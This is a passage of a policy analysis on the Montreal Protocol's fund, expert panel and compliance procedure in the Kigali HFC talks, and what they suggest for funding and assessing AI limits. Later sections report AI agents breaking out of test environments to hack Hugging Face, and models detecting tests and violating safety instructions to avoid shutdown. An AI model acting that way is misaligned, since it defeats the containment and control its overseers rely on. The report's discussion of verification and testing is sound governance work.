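| Help with patents and technology transfer | Fund | Patent costs eligible | Access to licences |
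| More time for hot countries | Panel | Test results, and an exemption with regular reviews | Whether alternatives would be ready |
| A full study of the economic impact on developing countries | Panel | Estimates of the cost to the Fund | Costs for each country |
| Leniency on HCFC limits in hot countries | Implementation Committee | Deferral for 2025 and 2026 | Any extension |

The parties settled the Fund's section of this list first. In Dubai they endorsed keeping the Multilateral Fund as the financial mechanism, with developed countries providing extra money if developing ones accepted obligations. Delegates could also leave details to the Fund's Executive Committee, and several suggested separating the funding demands that belonged in the treaty from those that could go into instructions to the committee. In April 2016 an informal group proposed solutions on repeat conversions and preparatory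 work (IISD), and the parties completed the package in Vienna in July.

By then negotiators had settled the main funding principles but not the dates. *Amendment to Montreal Protocol should be ambitious* (2016), a statement from the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi, reported that solutions had been found to the main challenges but that there were still six competing suggestions for developing countries' baselines. The standing bodies had little to offer on baselines. According to Down To Earth's *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna*, India was ready to consider an earlier baseline in return for larger cuts by developed countries, but they had not accepted this when the talks began in Kigali. When Kuwait presented the idea of two sets of baseline years on behalf of the developing countries, Canada objected that it could not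 negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which set.

On the last night of the talks, Russia proposed adding a sentence to Article 10 that would make contributions for HFC work voluntary. The EU, whose members paid about half of the Fund's contributions, answered that sufficient extra money had been a condition of agreement for many parties. Russia and four of its neighbours dropped the sentence but put on record their view that HFC payments would be voluntary. The EU's answer carries some weight because the EU, as a donor, would have saved money under Russia's version.

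The Panel's work met more resistance. In Dubai, Canada proposed asking the Panel for updated information and longer-term scenarios. India opposed the request, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were wary because it seemed to assume an amendment. The parties agreed on the request only after further talks on the margins. By the Kigali meeting, the complaint was that the Panel's estimates left too much out. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Benin, Egypt, the Gambia, Jordan and Kuwait, wanted the Panel to estimate every cost of conversion. Australia and the United States replied that the Panel could not give exact figures until the parties had decided what the amendment would cover.

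The Panel's members answered that the parties had often made important decisions on incomplete information and could update them through regular reviews. This accurately described how the Protocol had worked, but it did not address fairness. Down To Earth reports that a Centre for Science and Environment study called India's proposal the "least ambitious, yet the most equitable" and the North American one the reverse. The Panel had compared the same proposals only by climate benefit and cost to the Fund.

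Negotiators said much less about compliance. The Dubai list of challenges has no item on the Implementation Committee, although Paraguay, Cuba, Haiti, Mozambique and Niger warned at the same meeting that late payments from the Fund's agencies could put countries in breach. The one specific request came from hot countries that feared exceeding their HCFC limits if they kept using HCFC-22 in air conditioners. They wanted the Committee to put off such cases for as long as their HFC exemption lasted.

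The parties agreed to part of this. For 2025 and 2026, the Committee and the Meeting of the Parties would defer the case of a country covered by the exemption if HCFC-22 in the exempt types of air conditioner had caused the excess. The country had to keep to its HCFC schedule in other industries and formally request the deferral. By the end of 2026, the parties had to consider whether to extend the deferrals for two years.

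### How long new climate funds took

Without an existing fund for HFCs, governments might have created one. The dates of two new funds from the climate talks in the same period give a rough idea of how long that could have taken. The Green Climate Fund finances emission cuts and adaptation in developing countries, and the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage is for harm that climate change has already caused.

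| Fund | Promise | First approvals | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, for CFCs | June 1990 | 1991 | About 1 year |
| Green Climate Fund | December 2009 | November 2015 | About 6 years |
| Multilateral Fund, for national HFC plans | October 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years |
| Loss and damage fund | November 2022 | None by November 2026 | 4 years so far |

Governments promised the Green Climate Fund in the Copenhagen Accord and formally set it up a year later in Cancún. Its board approved the first eight projects, worth $168 million, in November 2015. Measured from the promise to the first approvals, creating a new fund took slightly less time than the Executive Committee took to approve national plans for HFCs.

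The comparison is unfair to the Multilateral Fund. Most developing countries had no HFC limit to meet until 2024, so a plan in 2023 was still in time. Smaller preparation grants also came earlier, so HFC spending began before the national plans started in 2023.

The loss and damage fund has taken longer to put its basic arrangements in place. Governments agreed to set it up, with a board and a secretariat, between 2021 and 2023. Its start-up phase began in 2025 and it issued its first call for proposals late that year, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), an article for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. After floods in Nepal and China in August 2026, the board had to hold an extraordinary meeting, where it provisionally set aside $21.6 million for a trial of requests outside the normal application period.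 At the climate talks in Antalya that November, New Zealand still thought the fund should approve its first requests before getting more guidance, and developing countries were still asking for stronger wording on developed countries' duty to pay.

Negotiators in Kigali did not have to deal with any of this because the Multilateral Fund already had its committee, staff, agencies and rules. Its budget cycle also adjusted to HFCs almost at once. On the Friday morning, a separate group finishing the terms of the study for the 2018–2020 budget left space for a paragraph on HFCs in case the main talks succeeded. That evening, after the main group reached agreement, the separate group filled in the paragraph, which asked for money to start HFC work in developing countries. The whole amendment had its first full reading in the early hours of Saturday, too soon for delegates to have designed a new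 fund.

But a new fund can start quickly. The Multilateral Fund was created in 1990 and was at work within a year. It was small, paid for a narrow list of industrial changes and supported limits that countries had already accepted or were about to accept. Donors knew roughly what they would get for their money. The two climate funds cover far more activities, and a country that receives money after a flood has no matching limit to meet. A new HFC fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund might therefore have started faster than the climate funds, if donors had agreed to pay for a second fund alongside the first.

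### Agreement in 2016, prices in 2024

Because the fund already existed, governments could also agree before settling the most expensive questions. In a paper it brought to Vienna, India had proposed that the Executive Committee write guidelines for HFC costs, with approval expected within one or two years. When delegates discussed it in Kigali, Canada wanted flexibility on timing because the work might take a while, and Australia called the timing crucial. Both sides therefore knew the job would be difficult, and it took the Committee eight years.

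The HFC negotiations lasted seven years from the first proposal to the October 2016 agreement, but fifteen years if counted until governments agreed prices for factories. Governments spent some of the time they had saved before October 2016 on later talks in Montreal. Countries also had to decide whether to ratify before they knew how much money they could receive.

Postponing the argument did, however, let countries ratify, set up licensing systems and begin collecting baseline data while the Committee was still discussing prices. If the parties had insisted on agreeing the thresholds in Kigali, they would probably have left without an amendment, because neither side was ready to compromise on numbers and they still had to settle the freeze dates.

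Creating a new fund wouldn't have avoided the delay either. Governments have set up the loss and damage fund without agreeing on how much developed countries must contribute. The Multilateral Fund gave developing countries a reason to accept the postponement, because they held half the seats on its Executive Committee and had seen it pay for projects for 25 years. They also distrusted it, so they wanted the parties to write the principles on repeat conversions and freedom of choice into its instructions first.

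### Diplomacy, industry and trade

Diplomacy between the largest economies explains the timing better than the standing bodies do. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, a year after China had objected that the Protocol did not cover the gases. Obama and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, supported using the Protocol's institutions in September 2014, and India made its proposal the following April. Over 40 ministers attended the Kigali talks, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Ministers' meetings on the Friday morning and an informal group that evening produced the final package. In IISD's *Durwood Zaelke Talks HFCs, Kigali and Multilateralism*, Zaelke, the head of IGSD, who took part in the campaign and attended the talks, praises the American team, Rwanda, Colombia, Mexico, the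 island states and the African group. But diplomacy and the bodies were not entirely separate causes, because the leaders had endorsed, among other things, using an existing fund and existing expertise.

Industry support helps explain why developed countries pushed for limits. Their chemical companies held patents on HFOs, and a limit on HFCs would enlarge the market for HFOs. Firms in developing countries often had the opposite interest. Thailand feared that its industry would not be ready for a freeze in 2024, and Indonesia, after consulting its companies, wanted 2025. Both accepted the earlier date to avoid blocking consensus. At a ministerial discussion in Dubai, India's representative said that intellectual property rights had harmed manufacturing in some countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2015)). Industry support therefore can't easily explain why the countries with most of the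 expected growth in HFCs agreed to limit them, though the Fund's promise to cover patent costs met part of their objection.

Trade limits on non-members helped persuade developing countries to join the Protocol in its early years, but they can have done little to speed up the HFC agreement. The ban on HFC trade with non-members starts in 2033, so a country that stayed out in 2016 had 17 years before the ban would affect it. Delegates were still clarifying the date on the final morning. China understood that the ban would begin five years after the controls took effect for developing countries, and India agreed. Five years after the later group's freeze in 2028 gives 2033. The threat may have more influence on the remaining 22 countries as 2033 approaches.

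Some participants also wanted to keep the Protocol going. One observer in Dubai predicted that without an HFC amendment the parties would start to meet only every second year, until the end of the HCFC phase-out left them with nothing to do. Experts, secretariat staff and the national ozone offices that depend on the Fund had reasons to welcome new work. If that affected the result, the standing bodies helped bring about the amendment partly by giving people a reason to want it, which would not show that the bodies worked well.

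### The three bodies judged separately

Nobody can measure how much time the fund, the panel and the compliance procedure each saved, because there is no comparison case in which the same governments tried to limit HFCs without them. Accounts of the Kigali talks also come largely from people with a stake in them, and many of the delegates quoted are anonymous. A government that demands money may need it in order to agree or may be bargaining for more, and its public statements would look the same in either case.

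The evidence that a standing body sped up agreement is strongest for the Fund. Finance was the main open question in October 2015, the parties had closed most of it by July 2016, and a large donor said that the money had been a condition for many parties. The Fund probably saved time in the last year, when delegates could refer to a known committee instead of designing one. Another fund might also have worked. The Global Environment Facility had paid for conversions in Russia and its neighbours in the 1990s, but developing countries did not have the same equal vote there. Money was also not essential for every party. The United Arab Emirates pointed out in Kigali that it had complied with the Protocol without grants, though it too was asking for future support.

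The evidence that the Panel sped agreement is more mixed. Its work on hot climates helped produce the exemption, which delegates agreed to in principle as early as April 2016. It could also revise its figures between meetings because its members, methods and channels to governments were already in place. A temporary expert group could have done the same analysis, but governments would first have had to agree on its members, and in 2015 some were reluctant to let even the existing Panel study the question. The freeze dates and baselines that took up the last week in Kigali did not follow from the Panel's reports.

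Judging by the record, the compliance procedure probably made the least difference to the speed of the talks. Governments had little reason to expect heavy sanctions in 2016, although Zaelke describes the Protocol as binding countries "under penalty of heavy sanctions", with funds to help them comply. The parties did not suspend a member's trade rights until 2025. At the Kigali meeting, the Implementation Committee's president reported a light agenda because most countries were complying. One of the committee's cases was Guatemala, which had exceeded its HCFC limit in 2014 but was already back within it and kept its access to aid.

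The mild compliance procedure may have made the HFC limits easier to accept, particularly for governments that doubted they could meet them. The lack of argument about the procedure fits that explanation, but delegates may instead have left it alone because the existing rules would cover HFCs without new text and they were busy with funding and dates.

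## Funding for AI cooperation compared with the Multilateral Fund

At the end of 2026, no international fund pays governments to comply with limits on AI, and no worldwide treaty sets such limits. The UN has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build and use AI, but it has not been set up. Existing public money pays mostly for adopting AI, through training, research and trial projects.

### What money exists

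In September 2024 the UN's member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI "capacity-building", meaning the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, mainly proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would give the least prepared countries a minimum of computing power, data, trained people and adaptable models, along with a national AI strategy.

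In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that on 23 November he told a summit on AI safety in Barbados that he "had proposed" a fund, and it mentions no pledges. The UN's progress page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, delivery of the 2025 report, which it marks as completed. The fund was therefore still a proposal and had paid out nothing. The UN does support a network of 27 centres for AI capacity-building in five regions.

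In November 2026, South Korea and the Asian Development Bank signed an agreement for a much smaller trust fund of $20 million. According to WAM's *ADB, Republic of Korea establish $20 million fund to expand AI* (2026), the Bank's Digital Sector Office will run it. The money is for technical assistance, research and preparing projects for the Bank to finance, including assessments of whether countries can identify and manage AI's risks. The agreement is too recent to judge by its grants.

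Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It announced $400 million in initial pledges and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years to fund open datasets, open-source tools and other public-interest AI projects. The $400 million includes public and private money that was promised but not necessarily paid.

Other announcements are larger but less certain. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. Guterres warned that several recent announcements in this field had no clearly identified source of money. He also found that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the funds announced so far, even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

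Private donors may move faster. The Gates Foundation has promised $1 billion over two years, fifty times the size of the Korean fund, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's version of an Associated Press report. About $400 million is for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for farming and $100 million for data in languages that AI systems handle poorly.

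### Four differences from the Multilateral Fund

| | Contributions | Recipients' say | Binding duty | Rule for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Assessed on the UN scale | Half the Executive Committee's seats | Limits on controlled gases | Agreed incremental cost |
| Proposed Global Fund for AI | Voluntary | Some seats on a steering committee | None | Country proposals, towards a minimum capacity |
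| Korea–ADB trust fund | Voluntary | No equal vote announced | None | None announced |
| Current AI | Voluntary | No equal vote for recipient governments | None | None in common use |

Member states had asked Guterres only for voluntary funding options. One of his ideas was for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion, the low end of his range, would take $2 trillion of transactions. He cited an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, so a similar charge would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion.

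Assessed contributions would in principle be more predictable, but governments don't always pay them. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid contributions to the UN and a sharp fall in development aid. In January 2026 Guterres warned of the UN's "imminent financial collapse".

Donors may also resist a UN fund for political reasons. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution that called for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Norway opposed it, and Ireland objected on behalf of the European Union, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)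 reports. These countries include most of the Multilateral Fund's large donors. Their opposition doesn't prove that they would refuse to pay. Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024. But Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured money even to take part properly in the next UN talks on AI governance.

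Guterres suggested a steering committee for AI funding that would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the countries that benefit, among others. He also suggested copying the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, with "balanced representation" on the board. The Multilateral Fund guarantees recipient governments half the votes, but neither of these options does.

Guterres would pay some grants in instalments, as countries reach milestones such as adopting a strategy or training a certain number of people. This resembles the Multilateral Fund's tranches, but a country that misses a milestone loses only its next payment and breaks no treaty, so donors get no limit on AI in return. They do get new markets and, he hopes, more countries able to help write the rules.

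The $1–3 billion is also not the sum of individual countries' costs. If the fund divided it equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, each would receive about $11–33 million. According to the report, the minimum capacity should cost roughly the same everywhere at first, which would make a simple formula possible. But that formula would be based on the cost of reaching a set level of capacity, not the extra cost of obeying a rule.

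### The extra cost of securing a model

A fund that pays only for compliance would need to know what a country or company would have spent without the duty. For example, if a treaty required developers to protect their model weights against well-funded hackers, the fund would need to know what they would have spent on that protection anyway. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

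Most of the equipment and staff would have a market price. The baseline is harder to establish, because developers already protect their weights as trade secrets. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $20 million a year on security, and the treaty's standard would cost $50 million. The developer had already planned to increase its spending to $35 million. The $50 million includes $5 million for network equipment that would speed up the company's ordinary work. The new rules would slow down 500 researchers, who cost $1 million each a year, by 4 per cent.

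| Method | Calculation (US$ million) | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with current spending | 50 − 20 | 30 |
| Compare with planned spending | 50 − 35 | 15 |
| Compare with planned spending and remove the upgrade | 50 − 35 − 5 | 10 |
| Compare with current spending and add lost research time | 50 − 20 + 20 | 50 |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, although all four methods use the same prices. The Multilateral Fund faces the same uncertainty, but it can compare a refrigerator factory's estimate with thousands of earlier projects. An AI fund would have few similar cases to compare, because very few companies build the most advanced models and their systems differ. To check a claim, its reviewers would also need to know where the developer's defences were weak, which is information the treaty would be meant to keep from spreading.

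Security costs also continue year after year, whereas a converted factory can run on the new gas for decades. If a fund for securing AI model weights limited operating costs as the Multilateral Fund does, it would pay for little more than installing the protection. The developer would have to pay for the staff, the monitoring and the improvements needed to keep up with better hackers, which could be most of the total cost.

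If an AI fund kept the Multilateral Fund's deduction for foreign ownership, it would exclude American developers but could still pay Chinese ones, provided negotiators also kept the Protocol's classification of China as a developing country. Western donors would then be paying to protect a competitor's models. They might still benefit if this kept the models away from criminals, but it would be hard to persuade a parliament of that.

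### The extra cost of testing

Safety testing by developers has a similar baseline problem, since many of them already test models before release for their own reasons. Proper testing may also cost more than it first appears, because a duty to test includes the cost of containing the models being tested. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers would probably tighten containment after such an incident even without a duty to test, so the incident raises both the cost of required testing and the baseline.

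Delay is a larger and less certain cost. If a mandatory test holds back a product that would earn $100 million a month, the developer could claim $100 million for each month of delay. But some customers would just buy later, and others would use the developer's older model in the meantime, so the real loss could be a small fraction of the claim. The company holds the figures needed to estimate it.

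The extra cost is much easier to calculate for a government that must test the AI systems its hospitals or banks buy from abroad. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. If the country has no laboratory and no plans for one, its baseline is zero, and the extra cost over five years is the full $8 million. To avoid arguments over each estimate, a fund could also pay a fixed amount based on a country's size, as the Multilateral Fund does for small countries that use HFCs only to service equipment. Guterres called in November for countries to become better able to test AI systems in their own conditions, so there is already some support for building this capacity.

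Incremental cost is easiest to calculate for countries that mostly buy AI and hardest for the companies that create the largest risks. A fund for national laboratories could improve safety where people use AI systems, but it would do little to slow or secure the development of more powerful systems.

### Pricing a model that nobody builds

A treaty might also forbid training models above a certain size or with certain dangerous abilities. The Multilateral Fund's method has no obvious equivalent for such a ban. The Fund can compare a factory's old refrigerator with the one it makes after giving up HFC-134a, but a developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing to sell in its place.

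Compensating developers for lost profit instead would depend on guesses about an invention. Suppose a training run would cost $1 billion and earn $10 billion if it worked. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected earnings equal the cost, so cancelling the run loses nothing on average. Cancelling it loses an average of $2 billion if the chance is 30 per cent, and $5 billion if it is 60 per cent. The developer knows the odds better than the fund does and would be paid more if it sounded confident. The calculation also leaves out what the model might have been worth to patients, scientists or armies.

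The Multilateral Fund offers one precedent for compensating lost profits, because its parties agreed that it could do so for chemical producers. Those producers had plants, output and sales records from which losses could be estimated. A fund could similarly use past revenue to compensate a company forced to withdraw an AI model already on sale. Cut-off dates for eligibility would also work for existing products, but any company could claim that it had planned to build a model that nobody has trained.

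A temporary pause is easier to price than a permanent ban. A six-month pause on using computers leased for $100 million a month would waste at most $600 million in lease payments, and less if the developer earned money by using them for permitted work. This figure leaves out any advantage a competitor might gain during the pause. That loss would shrink if all the competitors stopped together, so the price of a limit depends partly on who else accepts it. The negotiators would probably have to bargain over a lump sum, so the "agreed incremental cost" would depend much more on agreement than on calculation.

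### Offering access in return for limits

If the cost of a limit can't be calculated, governments could offer something valuable for accepting it. Researchers have proposed many institutions that would share AI or its benefits. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for international AI bodies. Their functions included building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, and distributing benefits and access. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed four bodies, including one to promote access to advanced AI.

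The usual precedent for exchanging benefits for restrictions is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the parties promised to share civilian nuclear technology. An AI version could offer cheap computing, use of the best models and training for officials. In return, a country would restrict large training runs on its territory, require tests or open its data centres to inspectors. Guterres's plan includes some of these benefits but doesn't require such commitments in return. He suggests that companies could provide computing or services below market price in exchange for access to new markets and talent, which is a commercial deal. He also suggests cancelling a country's debt if it invests in AI, but that condition would increase AI capacity, not restrict it.

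The main weakness of such a bargain is that few countries build the most advanced AI models. A government with no prospect of building one gives up nothing by promising not to, so donors would be paying for an empty promise. Defenders can answer that developing countries also used few CFCs per person when donors agreed to pay them, and that the money was partly meant to prevent growth in their use. A country that builds no advanced models could still host a foreign company's data centre and become a refuge from stricter rules elsewhere, which is a good reason to pay for its cooperation on licensing and inspection.

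The comparison with the Multilateral Fund is limited because any growing economy could be expected to buy refrigerators, but very few can finance a frontier model. The countries that matter most for a limit on training are also the least likely to need a grant. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Access to foreign models would hardly change the US position, since the country already has some of the best. The same month, the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents without a fund.

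Wider access to AI can also spread the danger it is meant to reduce. Unlike a safer refrigerant, a capable model may help its new owner carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. France argued at the same meeting that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Sharing nuclear technology has carried a similar risk. In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

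Donors could reduce this risk by choosing what kind of access they give. A developer can monitor users and cut them off if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that someone has downloaded. A fund could also pay for tools with a narrow purpose, such as advice for farmers or checks on medical records. These safer kinds of access are the least attractive to many recipients. A hosted model that a foreign company can switch off gives a government little of the independence it wants. Guterres warned that countries could end up as mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, and Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, promoted the November resolution as a defence against the "diktat" of a few states and corporations.

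The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that refusing access through export controls has failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its writers came from Chinese institutions, and China is the main target of American controls on AI chips, so the claim needs independent support. Even if it is right, imperfect controls may still delay the spread of the most dangerous systems, and a delay of a few years could be worthwhile.

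The power to withdraw access could help enforce the limits, as the Multilateral Fund's tranches do. But if a hospital relies on a model, cutting off the country would harm patients who had no part in the breach. Donors could instead withhold new models and leave existing services running, though this milder penalty would matter only to countries that still wanted new models.

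## Expert assessment for AI compared with the Panel

Governments get expert advice on AI from an international safety report, a UN panel, national testing institutes and an EU panel. All four assess what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. None of them has the job that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has for HFCs, which is to tell governments when a particular limit could start and what it would cost.

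### Who advises governments on AI

The International AI Safety Report came out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an advisory panel of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN guides the report, and the writers can record dissenting views. Governments set the broad subject, the safety of advanced AI, but don't send Bengio specific questions.

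The second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio discussed it that month with Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). When asked what had changed since 2025, he pointed to AI agents that work alone for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other. This was five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

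The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their task is to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and they can also write short briefs on subjects they choose. Their work excludes military uses of AI.

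The UN panel published its first report in July 2026, and the UN sent it to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. On the same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Their declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The brief probably did little to shape the declaration, because both appeared on the same day.

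National AI safety and security institutes work for the governments that set them up. The United States promoted an international network of them, which jointly tests advanced models, according to the World Internet Conference. The institutes also set research agendas. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists priorities such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing it.

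The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel whose members the European Commission selects. They advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. They can also warn the office, without being asked, that a model may pose a risk across the EU.

### Judging the danger and judging the remedy

Under the ozone treaty, the Scientific Assessment Panel judges the danger and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judges the remedies. In 2016, for example, Kuwait could not have learned from climate science whether an air conditioner with a new refrigerant would run at 50°C.

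The AI bodies mostly do the first job. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that some have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown. The September brief separates what the Hugging Face break-in showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not predict a severe loss of control.

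They also do part of the second job by judging whether technical safeguards work. The UN panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that these instruments rarely measure real-world effects. The September brief also reviews practices from other high-risk industries, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives no cost estimate or timetable for adapting these practices to AI.

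UNIN's November *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* is closer in form to the ozone Panel's reports because it compares options. It covers national training programmes, shared computing and local language resources, and finds that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. But its options are for using AI rather than limiting it.

The UN panel also plans a brief on how well governance instruments work. That would narrow the gap, but an effective rule can still be impractical. For example, compulsory testing might catch dangerous models but require more skilled testers than most countries have.

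Most proposals for AI bodies from 2023 did not try to fill this gap. Natorski describes how scholars wanted to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the CERN physics laboratory. Ho and colleagues proposed four bodies, one of which would have established scientific positions on advanced AI. The UN panel now does roughly that, and its mandate to summarise research without prescribing policy resembles the climate panel's.

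### Which of the Panel's features exist for AI

| Feature of the ozone Panel | Does it exist for AI? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions from governments | Partly | National institutes and the EU panel |
| Members who know production | Partly | The UN panel has at least one industry member |
| Cost figures for a proposed limit | Absent | None of the four has this task |
| Deadlines tied to a decision | Mostly absent | Reports are timed for meetings that don't adopt limits |

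Governments can ask what a limit would cost before they propose one. The ozone parties commissioned studies of HFC alternatives years before they agreed to negotiate limits. The UN's AI panel says it is willing to take on tasks from member states, so governments could already ask it such a question.

The UN panel on AI has a mandate to summarise existing research, so it could not easily commission tests or build its own cost model. The mandate also excludes military uses, although the same data centre can serve both an army and a hospital.

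Some governments and scientists may also worry that answering politicians' questions would compromise the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility (Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Under the ozone treaty, governments choose the questions and the experts write the answers, though this has not prevented disputes over the science.

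Finding members who know how the product is made would be harder for AI than it was for refrigerators. The UN panel includes Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, but the AI Act requires the EU's experts to be independent of AI providers. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Most people who have trained an advanced model therefore work, or have worked, for a company that a limit would affect. The ozone Panel's industry members had interests that conflicted with one another, but no large group of AI developers would profit from a limit on training.

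Barral's remarks show how hard it is to detect bias. In September, when a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, she criticised "investing in fear", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who don't work for AI companies, also asked for one at the same event.

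The lack of cost figures is partly due to a lack of data. The ozone Panel could use prices from the Multilateral Fund's earlier projects, but its high estimates for the 2016 proposals were still about 50 per cent above its low ones. AI has no such price record, so a first estimate would probably have a much wider range.

The AI bodies do work to deadlines. The British government published the first full Safety Report just before the 2025 Paris summit, and the UN panel finished its July report five days before the Geneva meeting. Governments used these meetings for discussion and adopted no binding limits. The EU panel comes closer to the Montreal Protocol's Panel, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk after a warning from the EU panel, but neither has to act by a set date.

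### Can inspectors check a training run without seeing its secrets?

If governments agreed to cap the computation that a developer may use to train one model, inspectors would have to establish how many chips a data centre has, how heavily they were used, and whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could easily see the chips and their electricity use, but the record of what the chips were doing is in code and data that the developer wants to keep secret.

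In a hypothetical data centre, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run at half that speed for 100 days and perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. A developer capped at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could have exceeded the limit by using all of that computation, or stayed within it if customers used half. An inspector who only counts chips and reads electricity meters can't tell which happened.

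In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training. Later work has looked for several independent checks, so that a cheating state or developer would have to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or properly tested.

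Low-warming air conditioners were at roughly this stage before the test programmes in hot countries. A feasibility panel could organise similar trials, in which one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. The panel could report how often the inspectors succeeded, how much secret information leaked, and how the results differed between new chips and old ones without security features.

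It could also estimate the cost of the equipment. If a monitoring device cost $500 and a chip $30,000, fitting all 20,000 chips in the example would cost $10 million, or less than 2 per cent of the $600 million spent on the chips. These prices are invented, but governments would want to know whether the real share was closer to 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

### How much access do outside testers need?

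A government that wants independent safety tests has to decide how much access testers get to a company's model. Testers who can only send questions and read answers may miss a hidden ability. The UN panel describes methods that search a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. At present, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

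If deeper access gives testers a copy of the weights, thieves can also target the testers' computers, and a national institute may be easier to break into than the developer. This is presumably one reason Singapore lists secure testing facilities as a research priority.

An expert panel could measure this trade-off. Developers could plant a known fault in several test models, and teams with different levels of access could look for it. If teams that saw the models' internal activity found nearly all the faults, and teams with full copies of the weights found no more, a treaty would not need to require access to the weights. The panel could then estimate the cost of the secure rooms, staff and computers needed to give inspectors access to internal activity. The result would depend on how closely the planted faults resembled real ones, because a fault that a model learned to hide during training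 may be harder to find than one researchers planted.

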